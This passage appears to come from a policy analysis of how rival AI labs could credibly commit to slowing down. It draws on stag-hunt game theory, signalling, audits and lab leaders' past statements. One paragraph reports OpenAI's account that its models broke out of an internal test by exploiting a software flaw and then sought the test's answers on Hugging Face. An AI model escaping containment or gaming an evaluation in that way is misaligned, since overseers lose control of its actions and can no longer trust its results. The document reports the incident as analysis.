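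Critics thought this fell well short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described Apollo's terms. Its assessors must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such programmes yet existed, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements.

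In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. He noted that OpenAI had linked the programme to the White House accord and had not mentioned the pledge of 12 September. The accord is less demanding than the pledge. In December, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wrote that neither lab was providing the full employee-like access it had promised, partly because both had intellectual property to protect.

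OpenAI did follow, but it offered less. Altman had adopted the phrase "employee-like access" before anyone had agreed what it meant, so OpenAI could decide later how much access to give. A matching pledge is especially vulnerable to this because the second lab gets credit for matching on the day it makes the promise. OpenAI would have found it harder to offer less if the original pledge had specified how many evaluators a lab must admit, which records they could read and who would settle disputes over redactions.

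Having METR inside both labs could still be useful, because it can compare what they are doing without either lab revealing its secrets to the other. But neither lab has made its conduct depend on what METR finds at its rival, which the single-auditor version of *Coordinated Pausing* would require.

Anthropic then made further promises without waiting for OpenAI to catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation and described steps Anthropic had already taken on its own. It had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would extend the delay if its safety work was not good enough by then. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) reported that smaller research projects continued. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted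 the delay.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art. During that time, it will not use the model for research on making the next generation more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days for a law that would bind every leading company, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The gap may mean that Anthropic would accept a much longer wait if its rivals had to accept it too. It may also just reflect caution about an untested rule, since Anthropic is treating the 14 days as a trial and says it may lengthen them.

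## Signals that could build trust, and what rivals could check

A pledge builds trust only if rivals believe it. Even in a stag hunt, a lab that plans to race has reason to make the same promises as a lab that intends to keep them.

The game theorist Robert Aumann made this argument in 1990. Farrell and Rabin retell it in *Cheap Talk* (1996) with two hunters, Artemis and Calliope. If both hunt stag, each gets 9, and if both hunt rabbits, each gets 7. If only one hunts stag, she gets 0 and the other gets 8, because the other has the rabbits to herself.

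Suppose Artemis tells Calliope that she will hunt stag. She would say this whether or not it was true, because she gains if Calliope believes her. If she hunts stag, she gets 9 instead of 0, and if she hunts rabbits, she gets 8 instead of 7. Aumann concluded, in words that Charness (1998) quotes, that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do". The two-lab example has the same structure, because a racing lab gets 3 against a careful rival and 2 against another racer.

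### Two tests for a promise

Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to a player's statement about their intentions. The statement is *self-committing* if the speaker will want to carry it out when the listener believes it. It is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to cooperate fails both tests. In Aumann's stag hunt, a promise to hunt stag is self-committing, because Artemis does best by hunting stag if she thinks Calliope will, but it is not self-signalling.

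Farrell and Rabin accepted Aumann's logic but still suspected that talk would help the hunters a good deal in cooperating to hunt the stag. They observed that people start from the literal meaning of what they hear and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. People also seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should.

Farrell and Rabin give an example from business that is close to the labs' situation. One firm tells a competitor, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." Each firm would like its rival to cut output even if it planned to cheat for a while, so the invitation isn't self-signalling. Competition law still discourages such conversations, and Farrell and Rabin thought that experiments and common sense generally supported the law. If talk can help firms raise prices, it can presumably help labs take precautions.

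In a footnote they add that the invitation would become self-signalling if a firm that cheated ended up sufficiently worse off than if the firms had never tried to cooperate. In the two-lab example, a racing lab gains only 1 by fooling its rival, so it would have no reason to lie if it expected to lose more than that later through resignations, lawsuits or its rival's retaliation.

Aumann's argument is strongest when the speaker has already decided what to do, because the message can then only influence the listener. A lab that has booked its computers and set a launch date is close to this position. A lab that is still planning its next system might change its plans after making a promise, because it now expects its rival to respond.

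### What happened when players could talk

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, tested whether messages help players cooperate in a stag hunt. The safe action earned 800 points whatever the other player did. The risky one earned 1,000 if both players chose it and 0 otherwise, so the trust threshold was 80%. Players reached the better outcome when both could announce their plans beforehand, but often failed to when only one could.

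*A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) gives figures from a later chapter by the same four economists, alongside their results for the Battle of the Sexes. In that game two people want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go.

| Who could send a message | Stag hunt: pairs reaching the better outcome | Battle of the Sexes: pairs coordinating |
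|---|---|---|
| Neither player | Almost none | 41% |
| One player | 53% | 95% |
| Both players | 90% | 55% |

In a stag hunt, both players prefer the same outcome, but each needs reassurance that the other will cooperate. A player who announces a plan and hears nothing back still doesn't know whether the other player believed it. Two labs in a stag hunt should therefore do better by exchanging promises than by relying on a declaration from one of them. In the Battle of the Sexes, the players prefer different outcomes, so an announcement by one player can settle which outcome they choose, but announcements by both may conflict. Labs that have to bargain over which of them slows down may face the same problem if they make their declarations simultaneously.

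However, Cooper and colleagues chose payoffs that made honesty easy. A player who took the safe action got 800 whatever the other player did, so had nothing to gain by deceiving them. Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton repeated the experiment and got similar results. They then changed the payoffs so that a player who took the safe action did better if the other took the risky one, as in Aumann's example. Players announced just as often that they would cooperate, but according to Crawford their messages were far less credible.

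Charness got a more hopeful result with Aumann's kind of game. He let one player send a message, and coordination was impressive when that player chose the message before the action. The evidence is therefore mixed for this kind of game, which best fits the labs because a racing lab probably does gain from a rival's caution. Unlike most participants in these anonymous experiments, executives also have reputations to protect, and they have far more to gain from a successful lie.

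### Acts that a racing lab would not copy

If rivals doubt what a lab says, it can try to prove its intentions with a costly signal, an act that a lab planning to race would lose too much by imitating. The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed this idea for distrustful states in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and later work. He explained the end of the Cold War partly through concessions, such as Mikhail Gorbachev's cuts to Soviet forces, that an aggressive Soviet Union would have been unlikely to make. In Kydd's account, a gesture has to be big enough that an untrustworthy state would not make it, but small enough that a trustworthy one would take the risk.

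The two-lab example shows why a precaution's expense alone is not enough to build trust. Suppose lab B has the stag-hunt payoffs and lab A knows this. B thinks there is a 60% chance that A is a careful lab, with the same payoffs, and a 40% chance that A has Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs and will race whatever happens. Since 60% is below B's trust threshold of 2/3, B will race unless it learns more about A. Before the labs choose, A can take a visible precaution.

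| | If A is a careful lab | If A is a racing lab |
|---|---|---|
| A's payoff if B trusts it | 4 | 5 |
| A's payoff if B doesn't | 2 | 2 |
| The most A would pay for B's trust | 2 | 3 |

The racing lab would give up more than the careful lab to win B's trust, because it intends to exploit that trust. A precaution that reduces the payoff of both kinds of lab equally therefore can't show B that a lab is careful. If the reduction is 1, both kinds will take the precaution and B will learn nothing. If it is 2.5, only the racing lab will find the precaution worthwhile, and at 3.5 neither will.

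The signal has to reduce a careful lab's payoff less than a racing lab's. Suppose A invites outsiders to spend three months examining how it tests its systems. This lowers a careful lab's payoff by only 1, because it was going to do most of that testing anyway. It lowers a racing lab's payoff by 3.5, because that lab has to do work it had meant to skip and loses its lead in the meantime. A careful lab then gets 4 − 1 = 3 by inviting the outsiders, which is better than 2. A racing lab would get 5 − 3.5 = 1.5, so it does not invite them, and B can tell from the invitation which kind of lab A is.

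B doesn't need to be certain either. If every careful lab would send the signal and half of racing labs would too, seeing it raises B's confidence from 60% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%, which is above the threshold. A fairly weak signal can therefore be enough when the labs already trust each other somewhat. If B had started at 20%, the signal would be enough only if fewer than one in eight racing labs would send it.

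Askell and colleagues thought companies should be willing to give up more for credible demonstrations that they intend to cooperate. They did not work out which acts would be credible. The two best-known acts of restraint from the period were both flawed signals.

### GPT-2 as a signal

In February 2019, OpenAI began a staged release of GPT-2. It published a research paper and a small version of the model but withheld the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). OpenAI warned that people could use the model to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the largest in November.

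A rival could read OpenAI's reasons for the staged release of GPT-2, try the smaller versions and check that the largest was not available for download. It knew much less about what OpenAI was doing with the extra time. OpenAI delayed publishing the largest version but kept developing larger models, and in May 2020 it described GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2.

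A racing lab would also keep its model private, to avoid handing its best system to competitors, and some critics suspected OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity. The delay did hurt OpenAI, whose name and early reputation rested on openness, and researchers criticised it for making its results harder to check. But a commercial rival with no such reputation could have done the same and lost almost nothing, so by the test in the two-lab example, the delay was a weak signal of willingness to race more slowly.

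OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was better evidence of willingness to consider misuse before publishing, and other groups did respond on this narrower point. OpenAI reported in August 2019 that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet released a model of the full size. The makers of Grover and the company Hugging Face had also adopted a staged approach. Later that month, two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the largest model. After that one release, the restraint of everybody else could no longer keep a model of that size private. Two months later, OpenAI released the original, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

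### The Claude that Anthropic held back

Anthropic's decision in 2022 not to release Claude was potentially a much stronger signal. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, the company said it had trained the first version of the assistant in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It said it had begun to deploy Claude once the gap between it and the best public systems had narrowed. TIME reported in 2024 that Dario Amodei had worried that a release would set off a dangerous race.

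OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and became the company that most people associated with AI. If Anthropic could have had that position, it gave up an enormous advantage by holding back, and a lab intent on racing would hardly have done the same.

At the time, however, other labs had little chance to learn from Anthropic's decision to wait. In April 2022 Anthropic published a paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, so specialists could tell that it was working on such a system. They could not tell from the paper that the company had a product it might release, or that it was waiting because it feared a race. Some employees at other labs may have heard this privately, but rumours would have been poor evidence of Anthropic's motive.

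Restraint that nobody knows about gives no assurance. If B was 60% confident in A before A secretly delayed a release, B is still 60% confident afterwards and still races. The delay may help by giving the world more time, but it can't move the labs to the better equilibrium.

Anthropic's later account of delaying its assistant for fear of a race could raise other labs' confidence in its future behaviour, but by then they had to take its word for the motive. A small company might also delay an assistant because the product was unreliable, because the company lacked the computers to serve millions of users, or because an embarrassing launch would hurt it more than a large competitor. These reasons are compatible with a sincere fear of a race. Dated internal memos, or an outside witness who had known of the decision in 2022, could have helped rivals judge how much each reason mattered.

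To get credit in 2022 for holding back a powerful assistant, Anthropic would have had to announce that it had one. OpenAI and Google might then have hurried to release theirs.

### What outsiders could have verified

Askell and colleagues pointed out that some parties to the debate on autonomous weapons had cited the difficulty of monitoring as a reason to reject strict rules. A rival that can't check a promise may refuse to make one in return. A year later, in April 2020, Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and several dozen colleagues from labs, universities and other organisations published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report on how developers could make claims that others can check. They wanted to know, among other things, how a developer could verify that its competitors were following good practices and not cutting corners to get ahead.

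"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" proposed ten mechanisms. The institutional ones included outside audits, exercises in which a team attacks a system to find its weaknesses, rewards for people who discover faults, and sharing information about incidents. The software ones included records of how a developer built a system and better ways to interpret its workings. The hardware ones included secure chips, precise measurement of computing power, and more computing power for academics, so that people outside industry could test companies' claims.

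Most of these signals would help the public judge a system, but fewer would show a rival that a lab had taken a particular precaution. If lab A promises two months of testing, lab B wants to know that the testing happened, that it was serious and that A acted on what it found.

An outside audit comes closest to answering all three questions. An auditor can read A's test results, compare them with the promise and check the dates without giving B access to A's secrets. The auditor also needs to see the decision to release, since a lab could run every test and ignore the results. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues recommended a task force to study how audits could work and who would pay for them, which suggests that such audits were far from routine.

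Audits had become more substantial by 2026, when METR and other evaluators began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, though on unequal terms. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had also run safety tests on each other's released models and published the findings. The tests gave each lab first-hand evidence of how the other's models behaved, but neither could see how the other had decided to release them or what it was still developing.

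Incident reports mostly show which precautions failed. If A publishes an honest account of a serious accident, B learns how to avoid the same one and sees that A is willing to admit failures it could have hidden. But a lab that reports no incidents may be very careful, lucky, or dishonest. A lack of reports is reassuring only if the lab would have found it hard to hide an accident.

By 2025, developers had formal channels for some of this. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023, agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A California law signed that September required large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office. The law calls for the state to publish only anonymised summaries. These can warn the industry about a danger, but B couldn't learn from them whether A was responsible.

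Compute accounting means measuring how much computing power a lab uses and for what. Brundage and colleagues wanted at least one lab to measure a single project in great detail, to find out whether others could adopt the method. If the labs had agreed to limit the size of their training runs, such records could have shown whether they complied. They could also show how much computing power went to safety work. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Fortune reported the following year, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received it, but outsiders had no compute accounts they could use to check.

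Governments have since taken more interest in labs' total computing power than in how labs divide it. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers must notify the European Commission when the computing power used to train a general-purpose model passes a set threshold. An American requirement to report very large training runs lasted from 2023 until January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Regulators can learn from such reports that a lab is training a large model, but even a rival that could read the reports would learn little about the lab's precautions.

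### When openness makes a race more dangerous

The 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues gave a reason to fear openness, since teams that learn they are close may cut their precautions to get ahead. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager reexamined that result in a model they circulated in June 2022 as a draft on "information hazards". In the published version, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), they found that the result depends on how decisive a small lead is.

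They kept most of the 2013 model but applied it to two states. Each state's performance, *k*, is still its capability minus its level of safety, but the state with the higher *k* no longer always wins. The probability that state 1 beats state 2 is

*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)),

where *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. If *m* is 0, performance doesn't matter and each state wins half the time. A lead of 0.1, which a state could get by giving up a tenth of complete safety, wins 52% of the time when *m* is 1, 65% when it is 6 and 88% when it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns into the 2013 one.

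Emery-Xu and colleagues then compared a race in which each state knows only its own capability with one in which both capabilities are public. In the public race, states that discover a wide gap between them compete less, because the one behind has little chance of winning and the leader can be careful without much risk of losing. But states that discover they are nearly level cut their precautions sharply. When decisiveness is low, cutting precautions gains a state little even in a close race, so the first effect is stronger and making capabilities public makes the race safer.

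In the case they plotted, with capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, publicity became the more dangerous condition once *m* passed 6, a threshold specific to that case. High decisiveness alone does not make publicity more dangerous. In the 2013 model the better performer always wins, yet for two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, publicity lowers the risk of disaster. With capabilities between 0 and 3 and an enmity of 0.9, it raises the risk from 13% to 27%. Capability matters more in the second case, so a state that knows it is strong can usually expect to win while being careful, unless it also learns that its rival is just as strong.

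It is hard to say whether AI labs were in the dangerous range. Emery-Xu and colleagues expected a race to be more decisive when researchers understand how to turn resources into success, for instance because the new technology is a version of an existing one. By that reasoning, the race became more decisive as labs found they could improve language models by making them larger. But a smaller team with a new idea could still overtake larger ones.

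They illustrated the effects with older races. Before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme a fairly low priority. The launch showed how close the rivals were, and the United States put its own satellite into orbit within four months. The missile race, by contrast, escalated because the United States lacked such information. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the United States, which could not check, built rapidly to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. These cases fit the model well, but they were chosen to illustrate it, so they do little to test it.

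### Showing precautions without showing position

Emery-Xu and colleagues vary only what states know about each other's capability, so their result doesn't directly tell us whether labs should reveal their precautions. But in practice, a disclosure often reveals something about both capability and precautions.

| What a lab discloses | What a rival learns about its precautions | What a rival learns about its position |
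|---|---|---|
| It tests every system for two months before release | The promised minimum | Very little |
| An auditor confirms that it did the tests | That it kept the promise | Little, if the auditor publishes nothing else |
| It is holding back a system that is ready | That it accepts a delay | That it has such a system |
| The size of its latest training run | Almost nothing, unless there is an agreed limit | A great deal |
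| The share of its computing power spent on safety | Its effort, but not the quality of the work | Little |
| A full report of an accident | What failed, and that it was willing to say so | Sometimes what its newest systems can do |

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach in July 2026 is an example of the last row. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, OpenAI said its models had broken out of an internal test by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, then looked for the test's solutions at Hugging Face. A rival could learn from this that OpenAI's containment had failed. It could also learn that OpenAI had an unreleased model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its systems could carry out a real attack.

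Labs can reduce the overlap by promising to follow a fixed procedure for every system, so that following it reveals nothing about any particular system. They can also publish details after a release, when the system's abilities are already public. An intermediary can hold information that neither lab wants to give the other. Farrell and Rabin noted that a mediator can ask each side for its private information and promise to reveal part of it only if the other side's answer meets some condition. An auditor could, for example, confirm when two labs had both kept their promises and otherwise say nothing, keeping their schedules and results secret. Silence would suggest that at least one lab had broken a promise, so even this arrangement would leak some information.

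### *Pacing the Frontier* and common knowledge

Two labs may each be worried about the speed of AI development without knowing that the other is. Even if A learns of B's worry, B may not know that A has learned of it, and may still expect A to distrust it and keep racing. Since each lab's choice depends on what it expects the other to expect, the worry has to become common knowledge. Public statements can make it so, but private conversations usually can't.

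*Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement published in July 2026, did this for one limited belief. Its signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". One copy lists 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, and The Decoder counted more than 1,200. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. The non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise the statement.

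John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He added that he would like the labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily before the government became involved.

His careful wording describes a much weaker belief than a stag hunt requires. The list of signatories shows that senior people at rival labs think a way to slow down may be necessary, but not whether their companies would slow down if the others did. The signatories commented in a personal capacity, and signing committed no company to anything. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no individual actor was willing to stop unilaterally, and the statement describes each company as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Wide agreement on that point may persuade a government to act, but it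 gives a lab no reason to slow down first.

The signatories also disagreed with one another. The Decoder reported that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one in a crisis.

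The communication experiments offer some support for their request to a government. Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio gave players an unenforceable public suggestion about which of several equilibria to choose. According to Crawford, 98% of players coordinated when the suggestion was one of three equally good and even-handed equilibria, compared with 40% when there was no suggestion. Suggestions of an inefficient outcome succeeded only 17–25% of the time, and suggestions of an unfair one 16%. A government might therefore help labs coordinate on a common pace just by proposing one, provided that the labs were in a stag hunt and the proposal did not obviously favour one of them.

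## What lab leaders said before 2023 about slowing down or joining forces

Between 2015 and 2022, several people who ran AI labs, or soon would, spoke publicly about slowing down or joining forces. How far a rival could have relied on these statements depends on what the speaker promised to do, what would trigger that action, whether it was conditional on what others did, and whether anyone could have told if the speaker broke the promise.

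### Altman's posts of 2015

Sam Altman wrote two blog posts about superhuman machine intelligence in early 2015, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and had not yet co-founded OpenAI. In the first, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called such intelligence probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity. He thought it could kill everyone without being malevolent, because it might use resources that people need while pursuing some other goal.

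In his second post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Sam Altman asked the American government and all others to regulate the technology. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) dates the post to the week of 6 March. Altman wanted companies to show regulators periodically what their systems could do, without having to explain how. Beyond "a certain checkpoint", governments could require developers to work on computers with no network connection, have a person approve each round of a program's self-improvement, and let outsiders review parts of the code. Altman doubted this would prevent anything except accidental errors, but thought it was worth trying.

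Altman wrote that in an ideal world, regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the ...". In the good outcome of a stag hunt, by contrast, everyone is careful. Most labs presumably count themselves among the good guys, so two rivals could both support such regulation while each expected it to slow down only the other.

Altman had no lab to restrain in March 2015 and promised nothing himself. He expected regulation to do little harm, since he didn't think a small amount would make American companies lose their huge head start. Ten years later he was less keen on regulation. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Transcript* that Altman and three other executives had urged senators to take a hands-off approach to AI.

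By the time OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman was recommending a different protection. He told an interviewer that "many, many AIs" would stop the occasional bad actor, whereas a single AI far more powerful than the rest would leave the world defenceless if it went wrong. Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, quotes this answer and objects that people were discussing who would "use" a superhuman intelligence as if it were a microwave. Spreading AI widely might protect people against a villain who controls it, but it does much less to protect them from a system that nobody controls, which Altman had treated as a separate danger in March. It also gives more developers a chance to build such a system.

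Altman thanked Dario Amodei "especially" for reading drafts of the two posts. Amodei later led research at OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic. He was therefore part of the discussion by 2015, but we can't tell from the acknowledgement whether he agreed with the proposals. His best-known act of restraint before 2023 was Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude, which the company explained only afterwards.

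### Hassabis and Musk in 2017

In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, held a conference at Asilomar in California. The institute lists a session on superintelligence for the afternoon of 7 January. The panel included Demis Hassabis, head of DeepMind, and Elon Musk, then on OpenAI's board.

Hassabis called coordination one of the main problems to work on. He feared a "harmful race to the finish" in which developers would cut safety work because it added nothing to a system's abilities and might limit them. He suggested that the most capable developers agree on safety procedures, and perhaps also agree to verify their systems before going further, even if that took three years. For comparison, OpenAI later took about nine months to release all of GPT-2.

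This is one of the clearest proposals for mutual restraint that the head of a leading lab made before 2023. Hassabis said that developers should agree, and "maybe" agree to a long verification period, but he did not offer to hold DeepMind back if OpenAI did the same.

His quoted words may also be inexact. They come from a transcript in the Trustless Computing Association's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight*, which contains many mistakes, such as "Eric Rinolson" for the MIT economist Erik Brynjolfsson. The transcript also omits the beginning of Hassabis's remark about safety procedures, which may have contained a condition. His general meaning is clear enough, but the transcript is too unreliable to support an argument that depends on a single word.

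Musk told the panel that the world was heading either for superintelligence or for the destruction of civilisation. That July, he told a meeting of American state governors that a company whose competitor is racing to build AI has to race too or be crushed, and that its shareholders will complain if it slows down alone. He wanted regulators to tell every company to pause until the regulators were convinced it was safe to continue.

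Musk described a company that races because it fears its rival, which fits a stag hunt. His description also fits a Prisoner's Dilemma, because he did not say whether the company would stop if its rival did. His remedy would work in either game if regulators could enforce it. Like Altman, he asked the government to restrain everyone and made no offer on behalf of his own lab.

In March 2023 Musk signed the best-known call for a slowdown, an open letter that asked labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but he founded a competing lab, xAI, the same year. Berkowitz wrote in 2026 that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, which is incorrect given that he signed the letter.

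### Leaders who saw no reason to slow down

In a webcast in July 2017, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he found it hard to understand people who wanted to slow down the development of AI, because AI would make cars safer and help doctors diagnose illness. On that view, slowing down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

In a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people wrongly assume intelligence brings a desire to dominate. Humans have that desire because evolution made them compete to survive. A machine has no such history, so it wouldn't want to take over unless somebody built that desire in.

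Hassabis answered a later version of LeCun's view in interviews with Sebastian Mallaby, author of *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of DeepMind. According to Hassabis, LeCun was sure that there was a safe way to build AI and concluded that developers would use it. Hassabis agreed that a safe way might exist but said nobody yet knew what it was. He also asked what would "stop half the world building it the wrong way" even if LeCun built it correctly. That second question is about coordination, and it would remain even if the technical problem were easy.

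LeCun did support some cooperation. 33rd Square's *A Super-Powered Panel Discusses Superintelligence* (2017) names him and Hassabis among the signatories of the Asilomar Principles, one of which was that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. But any lab that wanted a long halt that every leading developer had to join had good reason to doubt that Facebook would take part.

Larry Page, who co-founded Google and ran its parent company until 2019, may have rejected the premise for a different reason. Musk testified in April 2026 that Page had once called him a "specieist" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). If Musk remembered correctly, Page was questioning whether human interests should come first. Musk is the only source for this, and he was suing a different rival and had long feared Google. Page's view would still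 have mattered to other labs because he ran the company that owned DeepMind, and even a rival that fully trusted Hassabis could wonder whether Page would let him wait.

### Brockman's single roof

Greg Brockman spoke for OpenAI at a congressional hearing on 26 June 2018, two months after the lab published its Charter. He wrote in *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman* that any AGI project should leave enough time to get safety right, which included taking steps "well in advance" to avoid an uncoordinated race. He warned that a military race would pressure countries to deploy an AGI without properly checking that it was safe.

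He wrote that the labs were competing for talent and prestige for now, and that those with good values should see this as "friendly competition". But they would need to be able to "come together under one roof in some form" before building such a powerful system. He wanted companies to take part and hoped governments would too.

Brockman did not say what he meant by "one roof". It could be a merger, a shared laboratory or a treaty organisation with inspectors, and each would require a company to give up something different. He also did not say who would be in charge, or whether OpenAI would join a project run by someone else. OpenAI went further on that last point in its Charter, where it promised to stop competing with a suitable project that was close to AGI.

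His practical recommendation was much more modest. He asked governments to measure AI progress, partly because the officials doing this would then want to compare methods with their counterparts abroad. These measurements could have helped with a later agreement, since labs can't limit capability to a certain level unless they can tell when a system has reached it.

Brockman said little about slowing down. In the US House of Representatives transcript, a congressman asked the three witnesses whether losing dominance in AI would put the country in "a really bad spot", and all three, including Brockman, answered yes. When another member asked which countries were ahead, Brockman said the United States was possibly first and added that things would go better the more countries could coordinate on safety and ethics. He apparently saw no conflict between keeping the lead and coordinating with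 countries that were behind. The two may be compatible if coordination means common standards, but a country that wants to stay dominant will find it harder to accept an agreement that lets others catch up.

### A pause in the grey zone

Hassabis returned to the subject in March 2022, in *The promise of AI with Demis Hassabis*, an episode of DeepMind's podcast. The mathematician Hannah Fry asked him whether DeepMind had a responsibility "to hit pause at any point". He answered "Potentially", according to the published transcript. He said that as developers approached a "grey zone" before AGI, the best thing might be to stop pushing the performance of their systems so that they could analyse them in minute detail, and perhaps even prove things about them mathematically.

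He imagined the world's best scientists dropping their other work to help, like the Avengers. He had mentioned the problem to the mathematician Terence Tao, though he admitted he "didn't quite tell him the full plan".

Hassabis came closer than the other leaders to saying when he might pause. Earlier in the conversation, he had said that AI would begin to feel "interesting and strange" in a middle zone before AGI. The signs he was watching for included a truly original idea, a new scientific theory that proved correct, and perhaps a system that came up with its own problem to solve. But he offered these as signs of progress and did not say that DeepMind would pause when it saw one. They are also hard to apply, because scientists can take years to decide whether a theory is correct and may disagree about how much of it came from the machine.

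DeepMind's leaders thought the grey zone might not be far away. Hassabis said he wouldn't be very surprised to see AGI in the next decade or two. In an earlier episode, his co-founder Shane Legg gave it about an even chance by around 2030. In a written interview in 2011, Legg worried that by the time mainstream researchers took the risks seriously, companies and governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

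A year after the podcast, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all declined to sign the open letter asking for a six-month pause. Hassabis later gave Mallaby several reasons. Only the signatories would have stopped, he said, but a useful pause would have needed the whole world, including China. He also asked, "Who would have monitored it?" These objections suggest that he wanted assurance and verification before holding back.

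Another of his reasons was that chips and data centres would go on improving during a long moratorium, so many more people could build a powerful system when it ended. This would be a problem even if every lab kept its word, and it applies equally to a long pause in the grey zone. Hassabis may have thought that 2023 was too early, which would make his refusal consistent with what he had said on the podcast. His rivals had no way to know whether this was his view, since he had never said when the grey zone would begin.

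### What the founders of OpenAI wrote in private

Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, and the case made many of the founders' emails public. OpenAI published others that year. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects both sets. Dated emails are better evidence of what the founders thought than their later recollections, although the two sides in the lawsuit chose many of them to support their cases.

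On 25 May 2015, less than three months after he called for regulation, Altman told Musk he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to happen anyway, he said, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", which would support regulation.

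The email doesn't contradict his blog posts, because he had never asked governments to stop AI altogether. But it adds a motive that the posts left out, which was to keep Google from winning. It also leaves open which game Altman thought he was in, because he did not discuss what he would do if Google were willing to slow down. He may have expected Google to race whatever anyone else did, and so thought it pointless to hold back. Or he may have wanted to beat Google even if Google was careful, because he trusted himself more.

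Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to Musk in January 2016 after someone had sent them Alexander's essay on openness. Sutskever said it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He thought everyone should benefit from the result, but that OpenAI didn't have to share the science. Musk agreed. OpenAI was only a few weeks old and had publicly introduced itself as a lab that would publish its work freely, so a rival who took that description literally would have been wrong about its plans.

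In July 2017, after Musk had raised the possibility that China would take whatever OpenAI developed, Brockman sent him a three-stage plan. OpenAI would be a non-profit until the end of that year and a for-profit company with its own hardware from 2018. It would later become a government project, at a date Brockman left open ("when: ??").

According to AI Directory, a website that summarised the trial, Musk compared DeepMind to the Super Bowl and OpenAI to the Puppy Bowl, a television programme in which puppies play on a model football field, in a 2016 message about DeepMind's lead. In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever warned Musk, their fellow co-founder, against a structure that would let one person control OpenAI, because it could lead to the "AGI dictatorship" they feared from competitors such as DeepMind.

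In an email from early 2018 that Entrepreneur quotes, Musk argued that only Tesla could hope to "hold a candle to Google", and that even Tesla's chance of being a counterweight was small. He left OpenAI that February. In April, OpenAI published its promise to stop competing. In December, Musk emailed his former colleagues that they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

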